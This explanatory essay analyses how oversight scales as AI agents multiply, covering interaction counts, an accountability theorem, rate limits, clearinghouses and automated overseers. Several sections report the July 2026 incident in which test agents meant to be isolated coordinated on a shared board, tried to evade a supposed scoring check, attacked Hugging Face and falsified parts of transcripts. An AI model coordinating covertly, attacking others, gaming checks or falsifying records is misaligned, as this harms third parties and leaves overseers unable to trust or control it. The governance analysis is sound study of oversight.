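If any agent can deal with any other, $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. This growth is quadratic, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible groups with at least two members, $2^n-n-1$, grows exponentially because each new agent roughly doubles it.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible groups | Pairs in use if each agent deals with eight others |
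|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about $10^{301}$ | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about $10^{301{,}030}$ | 4 million |

Siddarth's claim is therefore true of possible groups, but almost none of those groups will ever form. The last column is closer to how people behave. Ruth could phone any of several billion people but regularly deals with a few dozen. If agents do the same, the number of actual interactions grows only linearly with the number of agents.

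The number of active pairs greatly affects how many officials are needed. Suppose one active pair in a thousand has a dispute each year, and each dispute takes an official two hours. Four million active pairs would produce 4,000 disputes a year, enough work for about five people. If all 500 billion pairs were active, their disputes would require more than 500,000 people.

The actual growth in interactions may lie in between, because agents can make contacts with much less effort than people can. If the number of agents grew a thousandfold and each had ten times as many contacts, interactions would grow ten-thousandfold. Governance capacity may also grow more slowly than linearly. The European Commission's enforcement team of 38, for example, won't double just because the number of agents does.

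### What 1,200 agents did in five days

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over about five days, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

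The investigators found about 70,000 messages among 1,200 agents, or about 58 per agent. That is about a tenth of the 719,400 there would have been if every pair of agents had exchanged a single message. But these messages were posts on a shared board, and if every agent had read every post, there would have been about 84 million readings. Counting messages can therefore greatly understate how much agents influence one another. The data also come from a single group, so they can't be used to determine how traffic grows with group size.

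The incident is more informative about how much human time a review takes. At one minute per item, reading everything on the board would have taken one person 29 working weeks. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and they also had about 1,300 very long transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

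The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents stopped running the next day. The investigators published their report on 26 August, which isn't especially slow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Much of this time would go into finding causes, so an incident with half as many messages might not take half as long to investigate.

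### Speed, compounding errors and collective bias

A single agent can also act faster than its overseers can check. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that manual checks and periodic reviews are too slow for systems that act at machine speed. An agent that makes one decision per second makes 604,800 between weekly reviews. A weekly review may be good enough if those decisions are reversible, but it is little help if the agent has been giving away its principal's medical records.

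CIP instead worries that a small misunderstanding of the original instructions will compound as agents respond to one another. It gives no measurements, and whether errors compound depends on how agents react to them. Suppose Ruth's agent starts half a day away from what she wants, and each round of replies multiplies the error by 1.1. After 50 rounds, which agents might finish in minutes, the error is 59 days. If each round instead multiplies the error by 0.9, because other agents ask questions or check the original instructions, it shrinks to about four minutes.

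The Hugging Face incident shows how far a shared mistake can spread. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would inspect how they had reached their answers, and they told newcomers the same. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built such a check. Attempts to get round the supposed check made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, which grew out of those attempts.

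Groups can also go wrong when no member has made an identifiable mistake. A simple example shows how the collective bias that Ashery and others found could arise. Suppose that each agent, when asked alone, picks a 14-day wait half the time and a 60-day wait half the time. But when two agents disagree, the one proposing 60 days gives way 60% of the time. If ten agents start evenly split and keep talking until they all agree, they will settle on 14 days about 88% of the time, and a hundred agents will almost always do so.

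To find this bias, an auditor would have to run whole discussions, and a discussion among a hundred agents provides only one observation of group behavior. Checking groups therefore takes far more resources than checking individual actions, and the results may not carry over to larger groups.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

When many agents contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that assigning responsibility becomes impossible beyond a certain level of autonomy, at least if it has to be divided among individuals.

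Their theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. If an agent drafts a letter and Ruth approves or rejects it, influence runs one way. If the agent changes the draft in response to her reaction, and she then reacts to the new draft, they are in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga want any division of responsibility for an outcome to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only those who helped cause the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
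- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of what it believes the supervisor can't infer. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and $c$ the number of people and agents in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in that loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above $1-\Lambda$. The shares then add up to at most $c(1-\Lambda)$, which is less than 100% when

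$$\Lambda>1-\frac1c$$

Suppose Ruth, her agent and a drafting agent form a loop of three. The threshold for $\Lambda$ is then two-thirds. If $\Lambda$ is 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. If $\Lambda$ is 0.5, each can bear up to 50%, so together they can cover all of it.

In Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a hospital with three AI systems scores 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667, while a trading firm scores 0.621 and would cross the same threshold if its agents were slightly more autonomous. In another, four AI systems help elected officials and their staff with tasks such as summarising public comments. The officials review all the output before acting, and the systems don't react to the officials during the same decision, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the systems are.

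That seems to favour one-way review over agents that report back to their principals during a debate. But an agent that keeps consulting Ruth has less autonomy. If 20% of its actions fall outside what she would approve and she can't infer half of its beliefs, it scores 0.1. The threshold is more likely to matter for agents that consult people occasionally and otherwise act alone.

The proof assumes that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed and that feedback dies down until the group settles into one stable state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that constantly find new partners or runaway errors, which are some of the hardest cases to govern.

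The foreseeability condition is also too strict. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and he kills someone. Under this rule, he bears at most 0.01% of the responsibility for the death, and nobody may be responsible for the rest. The same impossibility arises without any AI or feedback loop, which suggests the problem lies in the rule. Most people would blame him for taking the risk, whether or not he could predict the death.

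The proof also seems to have a gap. People can foresee a common outcome without knowing anything about how the agents think. If 95% of discussions end with some kind of waiting period, Ruth can predict one with 95% confidence. An intermediate step in the appendix includes this starting probability, but the final limit of $1-\Lambda$ leaves it out.

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that below the threshold an acceptable division always exists. The claim requires the participants' individual probabilities of foreseeing the outcome to sum to at least 100%, which they assume rather than derive from the model. Their results on 3,000 randomly generated systems matched the formula, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. They also conclude that more auditing can't solve the problem at a given level of autonomy. This is partly true by definition, because a tool that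 helps a supervisor understand what an agent believes lowers the agent's measured autonomy.

Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that the result no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole. Courts already hold several defendants jointly liable when a harm can't be divided among them. A legislature could make an agent's supplier liable for the full cost of certain harms and let it recover money from others later. Victims would then get compensation without waiting for anyone to reconstruct thousands of messages. Someone would still have to reconstruct them to prevent the next incident, but the work would be less urgent.

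### The load on public bodies

Agents may also create more work for institutions that have nothing to do with AI. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising signature collection and tailoring messages to individual voters. He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system needs only days to turn public anxiety about immigration into a ballot measure for mass deportations, work that once took activists years. Invented supporters flood online forums, and the measure passes with 58% of the vote. The scenario is a warning, and Altman doesn't claim to have measured an increase in initiatives.

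Agents could plausibly overload the initiative process, because the effort and expense of qualifying a measure have always limited the number of initiatives. A campaign that had to find 100,000 signatures by hand probably had many committed supporters. If an agent can find willing signatories in an afternoon, the same number is weaker evidence that people care. More initiatives would also give officials more signatures to verify, judges more drafts to review, and voters more to read. If the number of measures rose from four a year to forty and each took two hours to understand, a conscientious voter would need 80 hours instead of eight.

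Altman suggests watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks might expose invented neighbours on a forum, but they are less useful for sorting letters to a public body, because Ruth's agent may write a letter that she sincerely agrees with. Officials would do better to check that each signatory is a real person. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could also decide which proposals go to a vote. This would limit the time everyone else has to spend, but it would give the panel considerable power over the agenda.

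Complaints pose a similar problem. In the earlier example, an office with 30 staff received 40,000 complaints about votes that agents had cast. If each takes two hours, the office can deal with about 5,000 in 60 days, or 13%. But thousands of people may be complaining about the same fault in the same company's agents. The office could then investigate a few dozen cases properly and make the company correct all the others. Its workload would then depend more on the number of different faults than on the number of complaints. Someone with an unusual complaint might get grouped with everyone else, so the office would have to let people challenge how it had classified their complaints.

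### Rate limits and clearinghouses

A rate limit caps how many messages or offers an agent can send in a given time. If each agent can start eight conversations a day, a million agents can start at most eight million a day, even though far more pairs are possible. The limit has to apply to each person, because otherwise anyone who reached it could create another agent.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident each posted about a dozen items a day on average. A limit low enough to stop them would also have interrupted a lot of ordinary work. A higher limit might still have hampered the busiest agents, one of which sent hundreds of assignments to others. Officials would have to set the limit and rule on exceptions, such as when a hospital needs to contact 500 suppliers during an emergency. They should also publish the exceptions, because a generous one would give a company a large advantage.

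A clearinghouse is a central service that passes offers between agents and records the result. A million agents then need a million connections to the clearinghouse, instead of the 500 billion needed to connect every pair, and auditors have one set of records to inspect. But the operator gains a lot of power because it could delay some offers or favour agents from companies that pay it. Kapoor and colleagues want agents to be able to switch to a better matching service or deal directly with one another. Those options would discipline a bad operator, but the clearinghouse's records wouldn't include direct deals.

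Agents may also use other channels without permission. Those in the Hugging Face incident communicated on several boards, and the investigators' data missed a small fraction of the activity. A law could make agents' unregistered agreements unenforceable, which would give honest users a reason to register but would do little to stop an attack. People would still have to write the clearinghouse's rules and hear appeals. Participants could check its records against their own copies, and an inspector the operator didn't choose could investigate any differences.

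With committees of agents, proposed earlier for large deliberations, the number of meetings also grows linearly with the number of agents. A million agents in committees of five need about 250,000 meetings to reach a single result. Reading all the meeting records at ten minutes each would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work, so people could only sample them.

### Automated overseers

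When agents act too fast for people to oversee, the obvious response is to automate the oversight. Suppose agents take ten million actions a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and an automated overseer catches 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 109,000 alerts a day, and fewer than one in eleven are real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 456 people working full time. If the overseer wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless actions, 44 people could do it. Reducing false alarms can therefore save far more human time than slightly raising the detection rate. In both cases, the overseer misses 500 harmful actions a day.

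People can estimate how many harmful actions the overseer misses by reviewing a random sample of the actions it did not flag. A second overseer built on the same model shouldn't do this review, because it might miss the same things. Reviewers also need records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. An overseer that relied on those transcripts would have judged the agents partly on false information.

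Almeida and colleagues' deeper objection is that if only algorithms can control other algorithms, each new layer of oversight leaves less for people to decide. They regard algorithms as institutions because algorithms set rules for how people deal with one another. They want people to define and record agents' objectives, and audits to remain "human-led". They prefer many local centres of authority to one central system, and suggest supervised trials in which public servants and residents adapt the tools to local problems.

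Human-led audits are feasible if people choose the questions, draw the sample and decide what to do about the findings, but not if they have to read everything. Local trials would spread the work, but the same people would have to attend them, and small authorities might each lack anyone able to detect a sophisticated fault. These authorities could share specialists while each keeping its own power to stop a system.

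If an overseer can halt agents immediately, people can review its decision only afterwards. A temporary halt is usually easier to correct than a harmful action, but there are exceptions, such as halting an agent that controls a patient's ventilator. Legislators would have to decide in advance where a halt is safe, and the overseer could then act quickly in those cases without having the final say.

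### Representatives that decide at machine speed

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues for speeding up democratic representation. It describes a private company whose AI system obtains permits for a construction project and displaces many people before they can respond. The paper proposes that AI representatives use a detailed model of what the residents value to negotiate limits on the project as it develops.

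They think predicting preferences is only part of the answer, because preferences change and an agent that extrapolates from old ones isn't accountable to anyone. They would instead give the representatives a structured account of people's values. In one method, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Ruth might say she considers whether patients would be safe and whether someone independent had checked the model. Other participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and an algorithm combines these judgements into a map of which values should take priority.

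In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This result is encouraging, but the test didn't examine whether an agent can use the map to decide a new case. Two agents might both want to protect patients but disagree about whether a 60-day wait protects them. Some people may also object when others judge that they would be wiser if they changed their values.

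Edelman and colleagues want the representatives to give reasons that auditors can check, but they leave open how representatives that act too quickly for people to oversee could be legitimate. People would still have to supply the values, read at least some of the reasons and revise the map when they change their minds. Since an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence, an independent group of residents would also need to decide some of the same cases without seeing the agent's answers.

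The example of the construction project also has a simpler solution. An AI system can submit an application in seconds, but it can only get a permit that quickly if the permit office allows it. A law could require 60 days' notice before demolition, regardless of how the developer prepared its application. Edelman and colleagues warn that countries that keep human decision cycles may give up many of the benefits of AI and struggle to compete. This is a real disadvantage, but its size varies a lot between decisions. Waiting 60 days to demolish a street may cost the developer some money, while waiting 60 days to respond to a cyberattack could be disastrous.

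Representatives that act at machine speed are easiest to justify when they can only delay decisions. If residents' agents could suspend a permit for two weeks, people would have time to review it and make the decision themselves. The number of suspensions per resident would need to be limited, since the agents might otherwise suspend every permit. A court could also lift a suspension quickly if the delay was dangerous.

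### Authority over more capable agents

These remedies rely on people being able to recognise a good decision. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government depend on those who govern and those they govern having roughly similar mental abilities. Rost mainly considers a superintelligent AI that governs people, but suggests that part of the analysis applies when an AI system becomes much more capable than the people overseeing it.

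Oversight normally relies on several checks, as it does with central banks. A bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its governor, see whether inflation met the target and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that a very large gap in ability between overseers and those they oversee weakens every check at once, because each requires overseers who can judge performance for themselves. If three checks each fail 10% of the time, all three fail in one case in a thousand when the failures are independent, but in one case in ten when a shared cause makes them always fail together.

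People often supervise others who know more than they do. Patients can't follow everything a surgeon does, but they can see whether they recovered and ask another surgeon. But Rost argues that a much more capable agent could influence the measures by which people judge it, and that people may not know what would have happened otherwise. Ruth, for example, can tell whether attackers got into her hospital's computers, but it's harder for her to tell whether a 14-day wait would have been just as safe as a 60-day one.

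How serious this is depends on why people can't follow the agent's reasoning. Better tools may reveal reasoning that is hidden, but full access won't help if it is beyond human understanding. Rost acknowledges that a test based on democratic theory may seem bound to reject such an agent, but replies that the test doesn't reject everything, since it gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission.

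People need less understanding to withhold power than to direct how an agent uses it. With the expiring computing licences that Chandra and colleagues propose, residents can decline to renew a licence without explaining what the agent did wrong, but they still have to notice that something may be wrong.

Rost suggests using several AI systems to check one another and limiting them to tasks whose results people can assess. Mutual checks would avoid dependence on a single system, but they fail if the systems cooperate. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 50 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart were exchanging messages within hours of the first post. A government that used agents to watch one another would therefore need people to keep checking separate records to make sure the agents hadn't started working together.
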